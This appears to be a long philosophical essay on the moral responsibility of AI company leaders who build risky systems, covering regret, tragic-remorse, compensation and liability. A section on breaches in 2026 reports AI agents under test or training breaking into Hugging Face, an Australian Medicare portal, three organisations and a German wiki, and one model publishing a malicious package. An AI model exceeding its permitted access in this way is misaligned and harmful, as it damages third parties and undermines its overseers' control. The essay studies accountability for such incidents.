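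A duty to reduce a danger does not include permission to create one, so the high rating for responsibility does not leave AI leaders free to decide how to achieve safety. Aircraft manufacturers may not certify their own aircraft as they please, precisely because they bear much of the responsibility for preventing crashes. Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation, as in AI, the public is most exposed, while engineers and regulators are responsible for safety. Compulsory standards, enforcement and liability connect the two groups in aviation, but Saeri and colleagues found that such arrangements are either new or missing for AI.

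The leader of the cautious firm can't create these arrangements alone, but can support them and accept the decisions they produce. If a legitimate public body looked at the same figures and told the firm to stop, the leader should stop, even if he or she sincerely believes that the decision would raise everyone's risk from 10% to 12%. Because a leader who would obey only a favourable decision has not really asked anyone for authority, the leader should comply while trying to persuade the public body to change its mind.

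## Guilt and its public expression

Suppose no public body has told the cautious firm to stop, so it builds, and building really is the lesser evil. Its leader has then exposed everyone on Earth to 5 points of risk, for a good reason but without their permission. She may feel proud, sorry or guilty about this, and she may or may not say so. Her feelings alone don't make anyone safer, but they may affect what she does next, and what she says shows people whether she thinks they have grounds for complaint.

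### Regret, agent-regret, remorse and tragic-remorse

Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident regrets that it happened, but the driver also thinks that he killed the child. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, because only the person who did the act can feel it. Friends will rightly tell the driver that he was not to blame, but they would wonder about him if he agreed at once and felt no worse than they did.

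The driver may wish he had taken another road. He may also wish somebody had kept the child indoors, though any bystander could wish that too. Scarre (2017), in *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, allows both wishes but warns that people who dwell on outside causes and play down their own part risk cowardice or self-deceit. An AI leader who explains their choices only by pointing to China runs the same risk.

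Remorse is the pain of having done something wrong and wishing one had not. It is appropriate for a drunk driver, who can feel guilty even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Wojtowicz points out in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that a careful driver has no reason to feel anything unless an accident happens.

Regret, agent-regret and remorse do not quite suit someone who knowingly does a terrible thing for a sufficient reason. *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?* (de Wijze, 2022) gives an example, based on a real event in Frankfurt, in which a police chief threatens to torture a kidnapper to save the abducted child. If the threat is justified, which de Wijze leaves open, regret seems too weak for what the chief did. Agent-regret leaves out that he did it on purpose, and remorse would imply that he should have acted differently. De Wijze had proposed a fourth feeling for such cases in *Tragic-Remorse*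 (2005). He describes it as a special way of feeling guilt and shame, in which the chief does not think himself a bad man but feels dirtied by a wrong that other people's evil forced on him.

Scarre is unsure whether Williams's traveller Jim, who shoots one villager to save nineteen, should feel guilty, since Jim chose the lesser evil and hated doing it. He proposes a milder feeling that he calls compunction, a word he borrows from Hare, which is a lasting prick of conscience at having had to act against one's own values. Compunction fits better than guilt with the view that a justified act can wrong someone without making the agent guilty. Its weakness is that it is mainly about Jim, who could feel it about betraying his own principles and hardly think about the villager.

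### Three outcomes for the cautious firm

In one outcome of the firm's gamble, nobody is harmed. In another, one of the firm's systems disables a hospital's computers and thirty patients die, though building was still the right choice. In a third, everyone survives, but researchers later show that the firm's entry alarmed its rivals and raised the total risk to 13%.

| Feeling | No harm | Limited harm | Mistaken judgement |
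|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Agent-regret | Fits if exposing people to the risk was itself bad | Fits, but is too weak | Enough only if the mistake was blameless |
| Remorse | Does not fit | Fits only if the firm was careless | Fits, less so if the leader has a good excuse |
| Tragic-remorse | Fits if the exposure seriously wronged people | Fits | Does not fit |

If nobody comes to harm, it would be odd for the leader to feel only relief, even though the comparison with the careful driver suggests that she should. She knowingly imposed a large risk, while the driver imposed a tiny one of a kind that everyone accepts. If people had a claim against being exposed to such a large risk, she acted against that claim even though nobody was harmed. Still, she need not torment herself over deaths that never occurred.

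The leader can also be glad of the result and still regret her part in it. Wojtowicz describes a member of a firing squad who thinks the convict deserved to die and does not regret the death, but regrets being the one who killed him. Likewise, the leader can be glad that the total risk fell to 10% and regret that she caused half of the remaining risk.

When the thirty patients die, agent-regret clearly fits, but it doesn't capture the fact that the leader had quantified the danger her systems posed, whereas the lorry driver did not see the child coming. Williams's test for agent-regret is to imagine that an insurer pays the families in full. If this settles the leader's unease, she thinks of the deaths as a cost that somebody had to cover. If she still wants to do something for the families herself, she feels agent-regret. Tragic-remorse adds the admission that she accepted the risk of such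 deaths on behalf of the people who died. She wishes things had been otherwise, but not that she had acted differently.

In the third version she should wish that. Tragic-remorse presupposes that the act was justified, so it no longer fits once she learns that it was not. How harshly she should judge herself depends on how she made the mistake. If the evidence was good and she examined it honestly, she has an excuse, and her feelings should be closer to the lorry driver's. If she ignored warnings because the company was about to sell shares, ordinary remorse fits.

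A real leader will seldom know which version she is in. Walzer observed that politicians commit crimes that they "only think" ought to be committed. This uncertainty makes tragic-remorse rather too comfortable for an AI leader, because in feeling it she assumes that her choice was correct and that other people made it necessary. She may in fact have misjudged the figures and helped to start the race. She should leave room for the less dignified fear that she was wrong.

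### Weber's suffering leader

As Nielsen held, feeling guilty does not make someone guilty, and an executive who feels no guilt after a reckless release is still guilty. De Wijze accepts that feelings can mislead, but he thinks we can also learn something about morality from them, and that they can decide a question when theoretical arguments are inconclusive. Even so, they are poor evidence of a particular person's guilt. If two leaders make the same decision for the same reasons, the one who agonises over it is no guiltier than the one who doesn't.

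Walzer thought a politician's feelings also mattered because his willingness to acknowledge and bear his guilt is "the only evidence he can offer us" that he is good enough for politics. This evidence is hard to judge because anyone can claim to be suffering.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known portrait of a leader who suffers in this way at the end of his essay "Politics as a Vocation". Weber's politician wants to do good in the world and to save his soul, but discovers that he cannot do both, because politics requires violence. He knowingly chooses politics, without pretending that a compromise is possible, and suffers inwardly for that choice for the rest of his life.

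Walzer wanted politicians to have an inner life something like this, but he distrusted leaders who tell everyone about their anguish. Nobody else can know how much such a leader suffers for doing his duty, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". Walzer wrote that we suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, often wrongly but not always. Relying on a leader's conscience alone also sets the wrong limit, because he can keep doing harm for as long as he can bear it, even if the people he harms cannot.

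Walzer argues that the leader's suffering sometimes needs to be "socially expressed" because its expression, like punishment, confirms that certain acts are wrong. The suffering sometimes needs a social limit too, since a leader who believes he has lost his soul for good has no reason to protect it from further wrongdoing.

Sam Altman has sounded a little like Weber's politician. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he did not sleep that well and felt the weight of hundreds of millions of people talking to OpenAI's model every day. He worried particularly about small decisions on how the model behaves, and less about getting the big moral decisions wrong, though he said that could happen too. He may well have been telling the truth about his sleep, but listeners could not check this, and his distress did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. It also concerned how to run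 the product rather than the much bigger moral decision of whether to build such systems at all.

Walzer suspected leaders of showing more pain than they felt, but leaders can also be hypocritical by showing less. If Coxon was right about how senior people at AI companies talk in private, they are more distressed than they appear in public. Their distress may be sincere, but the public cannot learn from it that anything is wrong if they don't show it.

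### Whether reluctance does any good

*Dirty Hands and Suffering* (Tillyris, 2019) quotes Williams's practical reason for wanting politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things even when they are necessary, which is that only such people are likely to hold back when they are not. Their reluctance shows that they still take the rule against such acts seriously. It can also teach other people. An engineer who has watched her chief executive hesitate over releases, ask for another week and sometimes cancel them has learned that endangering the public is not routine.

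The effect may not last. Tillyris cites János Kis, who warns that politicians can gradually stop noticing what is morally awkward about their acts. AI companies release models several times a year, and the tenth release will probably trouble people less than the first.

People who continue to suffer may leave. Tillyris mentions Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats because he felt torn between politics and his Christian faith. AI companies have similarly lost troubled people such as Hinton and Coxon. If the most troubled people go and the least troubled stay, a company loses the reluctance that Williams valued, and the public should not count on the consciences of those who remain. Those who left may still have been right to go, since a person may do more good outside.

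Tillyris goes further and denies that a good politician has to suffer. He criticises what the historian Tony Judt called a "cult of contrition", and points to Sartre's Hoederer, who says calmly that he will lie when he must. Hoederer knows that lying does moral harm, but he doesn't agonise over it because he has accepted that politics requires such acts.

Tillyris is right that a leader's pain does not protect people. A surgeon who weeps before every operation is no safer than a calm one. But he does not deny that good politicians should acknowledge the moral harm in what they do, and this acknowledgement matters most for AI leaders. Reluctance is useful to the public when it sometimes leads to a refusal, so a leader who feels calm but demands a fresh justification for every release is more useful than one who suffers and approves them all.

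### Hinton's consolation

Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, gave the most famous expression of regret about AI, though he was not an AI leader in the sense used here. In May 2023 he told Cade Metz of The New York Times that a part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. When people asked him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it, but he had stopped saying that by the time of the interview.

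Hinton's remark is at most an excuse, which is what he called it. A justification would have to show that the work was right, but the likelihood that others would have done it shows only that his part made less difference. Although he was speaking to a newspaper, he was consoling himself, not asking its readers to forgive him.

In October 2024, after Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, reporters asked him again about regrets. He distinguished the guilty regret of someone who did what he knew he shouldn't from the regret of someone who would do the same again in the same circumstances but fears it may turn out badly. He said his was the second kind. This is close to agent-regret, and it is reasonable because for most of his career he thought machines more intelligent than people were a long way off. AI leaders cannot honestly claim the same regret, because they describe the danger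 while they build. They are deciding now whether to do what Hinton could only look back on.

### Anthropic's apology to its models

Anthropic published a more elaborate admission in January 2026 in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The company writes that it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this a calculated bet. It justifies the bet with the argument from rivals.

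Anthropic expresses regret in the same document, writing that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. By itself this is a bystander's regret, since any reader could share it. But Anthropic also concedes that it is not creating Claude as an ideal developer in an ideal world would, citing competition, limited time and resources, and immature science. These are excuses, though Anthropic does not rely on them completely and takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless.

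Anthropic also apologises to any of its models that have been "harmed or wronged by mistakes we've made already". The apology is conditional, which is fair because nobody knows whether an AI model can be wronged. People tend to distrust conditional apologies such as "I'm sorry if anyone was offended" because the speaker could usually find out. The word "mistakes" limits the apology more than the condition does, since a mistake is something one would undo, whereas a person with dirty hands has to answer for something she would do again. Anthropic is therefore apologising for errors it may have made in carrying out its bet, without withdrawing the claim that the bet itself is justified.

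Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, although anyone can read it, and its apology is to the company's models. The people whom the company's work endangers have at least as good a claim to an apology, because people can certainly be wronged, while there is real doubt about whether models can be.

### What executives have said to the public

Amodei has come closer to acknowledging the public's complaint than to apologising. On the CBS programme 60 Minutes in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one," Amodei replied, adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. He was admitting to viewers whom his company puts at risk that they had not authorised him to make these decisions, and he offered no justification or excuse. He did not say that deciding without their authority wronged them, but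 he connected his discomfort to a demand for regulation, which could eventually take some of the decisions away from him.

At Davos two months later, he expressed regret about the circumstances by wishing for more time. He also offered a justification, claiming that adversaries made it impossible to slow down. His audience for both statements included many business and political leaders.

None of these statements includes an admission that building the technology wrongs the public. Some AI leaders probably think, as Nielsen did, that a justified choice wrongs nobody. Others may have lawyers who warn them that a plaintiff could use an admission in court. Silence on this point is therefore weak evidence that a leader feels nothing.

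### Telling acknowledgement from display

Scarre gives a comic example of empty regret, in which a prime minister regrets that she cannot meet a member of the public to discuss planting vineyards on Snowdon. He is also wary of officials who express regret for the slave trade or the Crusades, since doing so is easy for people who had no part in the events. AI leaders took part in the events they regret, so we can expect more of them.

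An acknowledgement should at least mention what the speaker did and to whom, as "We have put you in danger" does. "AI carries serious risks" mentions neither, and an opponent of the industry could say the same. An acknowledgement should also reach the people concerned. When Anthropic described the danger in its share filing, it was addressing buyers of its shares, and warning investors makes it harder for them to sue later. The warning may have been entirely sincere, but it served the company's interests and was not an acknowledgement to the people at risk.

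A sincere leader also would not expect her explanation to end the matter. Williams thought that people who have been wronged for a good reason may properly reject the justification, even if everybody else accepts it. He considered it patronising to tell them that they are too involved to see the whole situation. An AI leader who apologises and is then indignant that people are still angry probably wanted approval.

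A leader's conduct is better evidence of reluctance than what she says, because professing reluctance is easy when it requires no sacrifice. If she says she is building AI only because her rivals are, one can watch what she does when they offer to slow down. One can also compare what she tells the public with what she tells investors and her own staff. Walzer worried that a suffering leader decides his own penalty, so it counts strongly in her favour if she lets somebody else decide hers.

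To meet these standards, the leader of the cautious firm could tell the public that the firm has exposed each of them to a one in twenty chance of death without asking, that it believes they would be in more danger if it had stayed out, and that it would make the same choice again. She could add that they are entitled to resent this. She could also name the people outside the firm who have the power to stop it, but only if such people exist.

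## What is owed to the people put at risk

An honest statement of this kind would tell people what the firm had done to them, but anyone who was injured would still have hospital bills to pay. Several philosophers argue that a person can owe compensation for harm even when she did the right thing, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota took the same view in 1910. The leader may think she owes nothing in that case, because companies normally pay only for what they do wrong.

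### Debts that follow a justified act

The "duty to make reparations" that Walzer mentioned comes from Robert Nozick's early article *Moral Complications and Moral Structures* (1968). Nozick imagined two open-ended lists of an act's features, one of those that count against it and one of those that count in its favour. Roughly, an act is permissible if the features in its favour outweigh those against it and no better alternative is available. But the agent may still have a duty because of the features that were outweighed. For example, a guest who misses a dinner because she stopped to help an accident victim must ring her hostess as soon as she decently can and explain.

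Nozick believed that whenever someone owes amends of this kind, the act would have been wrong if a suitable alternative had been available. Compensating her victims therefore does not excuse a leader from looking for a less harmful option. He also thought the duty to make amends was probably stronger, and the amends perhaps larger, when the act achieves some good than when it prevents something worse. On this view, a leader who endangers people to protect them from reckless rivals owes them less than one who endangers them to cure diseases sooner. Most AI leaders give both reasons, and they owe more the more they rely on the second.

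Nozick allowed a possible exception for Good Samaritans. If someone can save a stranger's life only by damaging a bystander's property, he may not have to pay for the damage, though he should still explain it. Perhaps the person he saved should pay. An AI leader could claim this exception on the ground that her firm is rescuing everybody from its rivals. The claim would have some merit if the firm gained nothing from the rescue, and governments might then fairly share the cost on behalf of the people made safer. But a company that uses its position in the AI race to sell shares does gain, so it should pay first.

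*Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) gives the best-known example of this idea. A blizzard traps a hiker in the mountains. She smashes the window of a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought she was justified, and that almost everyone would agree she owes the owner compensation. He concluded that she had infringed the owner's right, since otherwise any help she gave him would be charity rather than something she owed.

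One can object that the owner's right never covered emergencies. If the right always allowed entry to anyone who would otherwise freeze, the hiker infringed nothing. Feinberg answered that this abandons the way most people understand such rights. A defender of the objection could revise the right so that people who would freeze may enter if they pay afterwards. That gives the correct result, but the owner can then demand payment on either account, so the disagreement is mostly about wording.

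The philosopher Loren Lomasky says the debt arises because the owner has a life and projects of his own. According to Chapman, in *NOMOS XXXIII*, Lomasky thinks even a justified break-in upsets a moral balance that only compensation can restore.

Feinberg also discussed a grimmer case of Thomson's, in which an attacker ties a child to the front of his tank and drives at a woman who has nowhere to hide. She destroys the tank, killing both the attacker and the child. She owes the attacker's family nothing, but has a strong obligation to make things right somehow with the child's parents. The people an AI company harms are like the child, since they threatened nobody.

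De Wijze connects restitution with tragic-remorse because someone who feels tragic-remorse wants to make amends to the person they wronged. This can apply even to a victim who deserves little sympathy. In the Frankfurt kidnapping, which is de Wijze's example, a court later ordered the state of Hesse to pay the kidnapper 3,000 euros because the police had threatened to torture him. The court considered the threat unlawful, so its order does not prove that victims of justified acts are owed compensation. But someone who thinks the police chief was right to make the threat could still accept that the state should pay.

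### The ship and the dock

On 27 November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the crew finished, at about ten at night, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and they could not get a tug. The ship would have drifted away if they had cast off, so they kept it tied up. Whenever a rope chafed or broke, they replaced it, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

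In *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the court agreed that the crew had shown "good judgment and prudent seamanship", but upheld the award because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. The court compared the shipowner to a starving man who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can. Judge Lewis dissented because he thought that a careful master who could not safely leave was not at fault, and that the damage was an inevitable accident.

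An economist might accept the verdict and still deny that anyone had infringed a right. A commentary published with *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* calls the role of fault misleading. It argues that neither side was to blame, so the law should place the cost on whoever could have avoided the damage most cheaply. The crew were better able than the dock's owners to judge whether saving the ship was worth the damage, so the shipowner should pay. On this reading, compensation is a sensible way to divide a loss, and paying it no more implies a wrong than paying a tax does.

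Suppose the dock's owners could have prevented all the damage by hanging a few dollars' worth of old rope along the edge. On the economic reading, they would bear the loss, because they could have avoided it most cheaply. Many people would still want the shipowner to pay something, because he saved his ship by using their dock. The economic reading also leaves out part of what the hiker owes. Even if the cabin owner's insurer replaced the furniture, the hiker would have treated the owner badly if he never wrote to say who had burned it, or why.

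Still, the objection is partly right. The duty to pay does not show that the shipowner wronged anyone, and the court did not say that he had. The duty fits Thomson's idea of infringing a right without violating it, and an AI leader can accept such a duty without accepting Walzer's claim that she is guilty. Under both theories she would still have to pay, because her firm risked other people's safety for its own purposes and can prevent its systems from attacking a hospital much more easily than the hospital can.

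The court also said that if the ropes had broken without negligence and the storm had carried the ship into another dock, its owner would have owed nothing. An AI system that escapes from a test looks more like the drifting ship than the tethered one, since nobody directed it at the people it harmed. A company could therefore accept the decision and still refuse to pay for accidents that it had taken proper care to prevent.

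But people who blast rock with explosives or keep tigers generally have to pay for any harm that results, however careful they were, because they chose to bring an unusual danger near other people. Lawyers call this strict liability. A rogue AI system is a risk that a few companies impose on everybody else, unlike the risk of a broken rope, which shipowners in a harbour all impose on one another. The cautious firm's leader had also put a figure on the danger before she built anything, so she cannot treat a failure of the kind she predicted as bad luck.

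### Duties before anyone is hurt

If the leader will owe compensation after a disaster, she should make sure beforehand that the firm can pay it. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance each year that one of the firm's systems will cause a disaster like the one at the hospital, leading to $300 million in claims. The expected cost is $30 million a year, but a reserve of that size would cover only a tenth of the claims. The firm needs either the full $300 million in reserve or an insurer that can spread the loss among many clients.

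The firm's lenders should also be unable to claim the money. AI companies borrow and spend heavily, and one that causes a disaster may go bankrupt. Its victims would then have to compete with banks and suppliers for whatever was left. American nuclear power offers a partial model. Plant operators must carry private insurance, and they all contribute to a shared fund after a sufficiently costly accident at any reactor. A similar fund for AI would give each company a financial reason, which it lacks in the current race, to care how recklessly its rivals behave.

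Precaution comes before compensation, because most people would rather not be injured than be compensated for an injury. Disclosure lets other people take precautions too. A hospital that knows AI agents have been breaking into systems like its own can disconnect some of its machines or hire someone to check them. If the AI company keeps quiet to protect its reputation, it denies the hospital that chance and leaves it exposed to a danger it never chose.

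Insurance and precaution also work best together. An insurer can charge careful companies less and refuse to cover careless ones. But insurers base their prices on past claims, and the dangers that AI leaders fear most have led to few. A low premium may therefore mean only that the insurer has not considered those dangers.

### The breaches of 2026

After a harm, the people responsible have to find the victims, tell them what happened, help them recover, pay for the damage, apologise where an apology is due and prevent a repeat. These duties arose for AI companies several times in 2026, when agents they were testing or training broke into other people's computers. The breaches were accidents, not lesser evils that a leader chose, but they happened in programmes that AI leaders had chosen to run, and some of those leaders defend the programmes as the lesser evil.

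| Victim | Date of the breach | Company's disclosure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | A technical report in August |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | A halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause in riskier training |
| Australian government | 19 June | 10 September | An offer of a briefing, and later an apology, a task force and a promise of faster notice |

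The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, reported that the models which accessed Hugging Face were taking a test designed to measure their maximum hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In a letter to Sam Altman dated 9 September, the American senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI first disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Disclosing it within a day was reasonably prompt. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its own investigation of the agents' behaviour in August.

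Telling the victim what happened is part of repair, because Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had touched. But a technical report does not compensate Hugging Face for the time its engineers spent responding to the attack. Any claim for compensation would be simpler here than for the damage to the dock, because the agents faced no emergency and the company testing them had failed to contain them.

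OpenAI was much slower to admit another incident. A swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. The company conceded that such incidents called for more openness (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Days later, researchers said the agents had reached at least twelve more websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). Blumenthal complained that the agents' campaign was larger than OpenAI had admitted, and that the company had reportedly restricted independent auditing of its failures.

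Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that one model had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both measures are worthwhile because they protect possible future victims, but they repair nothing for the three organisations, whose claims against Anthropic would be the same if it never ran another test.

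Some victims do not know that anything has happened to them, so a company also has a duty to look for them. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the attack on Hugging Face. The company was looking for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *OpenAI przeprasza*. OpenAI found the breach that had drawn the committee's attention to the subject through its own search.

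### The Medicare portal and the October hearing

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

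OpenAI sent the notice by email to an address where the public can report security problems. It explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. It also helpfully offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* points out that Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI clearly had a more direct way to reach the government, though the meeting does not show that Altman knew about the breach.

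OpenAI apologised in late September and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at the start of his evidence to the parliamentary committee. Altman had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying "Our response here was not good enough" and reports his view that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He promised immediate notice of breaches, regular updates, closer monitoring of training and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

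This apology was better than most public statements by executives about AI risk. Kwon named a failure, said it was the company's and addressed the people it concerned. He also offered excuses. He called the breaches accidental and, according to TVN24, said staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. That explains why they chose that inbox, but not why a month passed before they sent the email.

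Kwon also said that OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is good evidence that the company had improved its disclosure, but the fact that another breach occurred is less encouraging about its prevention.

The measures Kwon promised did not include payment. The damage was small compared with what AI leaders warn about, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor. But the agency's analysts had to work overnight to investigate it, and Australian taxpayers pay their wages. OpenAI could reasonably have offered to cover that cost without waiting for anyone to sue. An apology acknowledges the agency's grievance but still leaves the agency bearing the cost of OpenAI's mistake.

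The Australian public also had a claim to information from its own government. In November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review but did not release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One was to consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a fixed time. The government may have good security reasons for withholding some details, but it is awkward to demand openness from a company while keeping the whole report secret.

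### When the risk comes to nothing

Even if the cautious firm's systems never hurt anybody, leaving no injury to compensate, the firm owes people an account of the danger it exposed them to, including any near misses. Similarly, the hiker would still owe the cabin's owner a note if she had found the door unlocked, sat out the storm and touched nothing. Other companies could learn from the near misses, and the public needs to know about them to judge whether the next model is worth the risk.

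It is less clear that the firm owes people money for having been in danger. People who come through unharmed have not lost anything that a payment would replace. Nor could any company pay everyone for the risk itself. If we value a life at $1 million, far below the figure that American regulators use, a 5% risk of death comes to $50,000 per person. For 8 billion people, that is $400 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

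People who were put at risk but not harmed still bore the risk while others collected the profits, so Hansson's demand for a fair exchange applies even after the danger has passed. It also seems wrong for the firm to treat a lucky escape as money saved. If it set up a fund for possible victims, it should keep the fund for as long as it keeps releasing models.

### When nobody is left to repay

When the child on the tank dies, Feinberg looks to her parents as the people to compensate. The firm could likewise compensate the families of thirty dead patients, though money and apologies would not reach the patients themselves. After an extinction, neither the families nor the firm would exist. Even a disaster that killed 100 million people would leave claims of $100 trillion at $1 million a life, and some survivors would have valid claims against a company that no longer existed.

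A leader cannot defend risking a catastrophe by promising compensation, because the disaster she most fears would kill the people she made the promise to. Compensation could still help after a breach at a hospital, but she has to fulfil much of her duty in advance, while people are alive. She could pay to protect hospitals and power grids, fund openly available research on controlling AI, or fund efforts to change the conditions that made her act necessary, as Coady demands of leaders. People would benefit from these measures even if a rival's system caused the catastrophe.

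Better defences for the power grid do not fully replace the repair that the leader could never make, because nobody agreed to accept them in exchange for a one in twenty chance of death. The impossibility of repair must therefore also count against taking the risk, and Nozick's account helps to explain why. He treated the failure to make amends as a further feature that counts against a whole course of action, though other considerations can outweigh it. If the leader can see from the start that she could never make amends to her victims, she should count that failure, as well as the deaths, against building now.

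This doesn't mean she must stay out, since a catastrophe caused by the rivals would be just as irreparable. But she would owe a debt only for the 5 points of risk that her own firm creates. She could never make amends for that harm, which is a good reason to think that creating a risk is at least somewhat worse than leaving one in place, and this reduces an already narrow margin.

### Charging developers for the risk

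Ordinary liability gives companies too little reason to worry about disasters that would bankrupt them, because they cannot lose more than they have. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed applying strict liability to the most dangerous AI development and requiring developers to carry insurance. When an AI system causes harm that the company can pay for, he would also let courts add punitive damages on top of compensation, to reflect the much larger disaster the system might have caused.

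Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, far more than its developer could ever pay. The expected loss is $100 million. Suppose also that the system will probably cause $20 million of ordinary harm, for which courts can make the developer pay. To charge for the whole risk, they would add $5 of punitive damages to every $1 of compensation:

$100 million ÷ $20 million = 5

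A developer whose system did $2 million of damage would then pay $12 million. Even if the disaster never happened, the developer would have had a financial reason to make it less likely.

Weil's approach is an ingenious answer to the problem that nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, and it would suit the events of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, but it was a small example of what Amodei fears could happen to much of the internet. Under Weil's approach, a court could consider that larger danger while there was still a company to pay and a victim to receive the money.

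It has serious limits. It can charge only for disasters that give some warning. If a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do enormous harm, there will be no earlier, smaller case to bring to court. The damages also become too large to pay when the risk is as large as the cautious firm's. Charging for an expected loss of $400 trillion would bankrupt any company at its first minor accident, and once a penalty is large enough to do that, a greater danger adds nothing to it. Compulsory insurance helps with large disasters that leave people alive to make claims, but an insurer has no financial reason to charge for extinction, since it would never have to pay.

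Heavy damages may also tempt a company to hide the smaller incidents that everyone could learn from. Australia's planned rules address this by giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. That seems a sensible compromise if the protection covers only the penalty for the incident and victims can still recover their losses.

Weil's most distinctive idea, allowing punitive damages without malice or recklessness, remains a proposal. American courts ordinarily require one of these or something close to them. The US Supreme Court also held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. A company would surely cite that decision against an award based on danger to the whole world, although a risk that has injured nobody is not quite the same as an injury.

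European law is stricter in some respects. Under a revised directive, producers of defective software, including AI, will be liable without proof of fault for certain harms from products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals, not government agencies, can claim compensation under the directive. It would also be hard to apply to an unreleased agent that a company is still testing, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

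Australian law offered little more. Police had opened no investigation of the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics reports that OpenAI had broken no current law and was not expected to face consequences. A year earlier, by contrast, a court had ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a breach of personal data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australian Clinical Labs* (2025) explains that taking a few weeks to notify the privacy regulator was itself a serious breach of the law. OpenAI waited about as long, but its agent had apparently taken no personal data. Disclosing such an incident was still voluntary, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, although OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring it.

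## How leaders with dirty hands should answer for the choice

A company can pay every claim against it while the executive who made the decision keeps her job, her shares and her reputation. Walzer thought that a politician with dirty hands should be punished personally. Such a politician "commits a determinate crime, and he must pay a determinate penalty", after which his hands are clean again, or as clean as human hands can be.

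### The assassin and the protester

Walzer found this idea in Catholic teaching and in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about Russian revolutionaries who plot to kill a Grand Duke. One of them, Kaliayev, does not throw his bomb when he sees children in the carriage. He kills the duke at the next attempt, then refuses to let the duke's widow seek a pardon for him. He and his friends agree to be criminals but believe nobody can reproach them, because they are ready to die for what they do. In Walzer's reading, their execution completes the act and ends their guilt, so they die happy.

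Walzer admitted that this was extreme and drew a milder comparison with civil disobedience. A protester who lies down in front of an army lorry breaks the law for a moral reason and lets the police arrest her, so the state punishes her. By contrast, a politician who orders torture breaks a moral rule for reasons of state, and usually nobody punishes him because he acts in an official capacity. Walzer thought that if somebody did, we could honour the politician for the good he had done and punish him for the bad. But Walzer could think of no authority to trust with the task except a priest.

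An AI leader is even less likely to face a penalty. The leader of the cautious firm breaks no law by building and has no voters to vote her out, and investors will probably reward her. She could punish herself by giving away her money, but she would then be setting her own penalty, which is what Walzer disliked about Weber's suffering politician.

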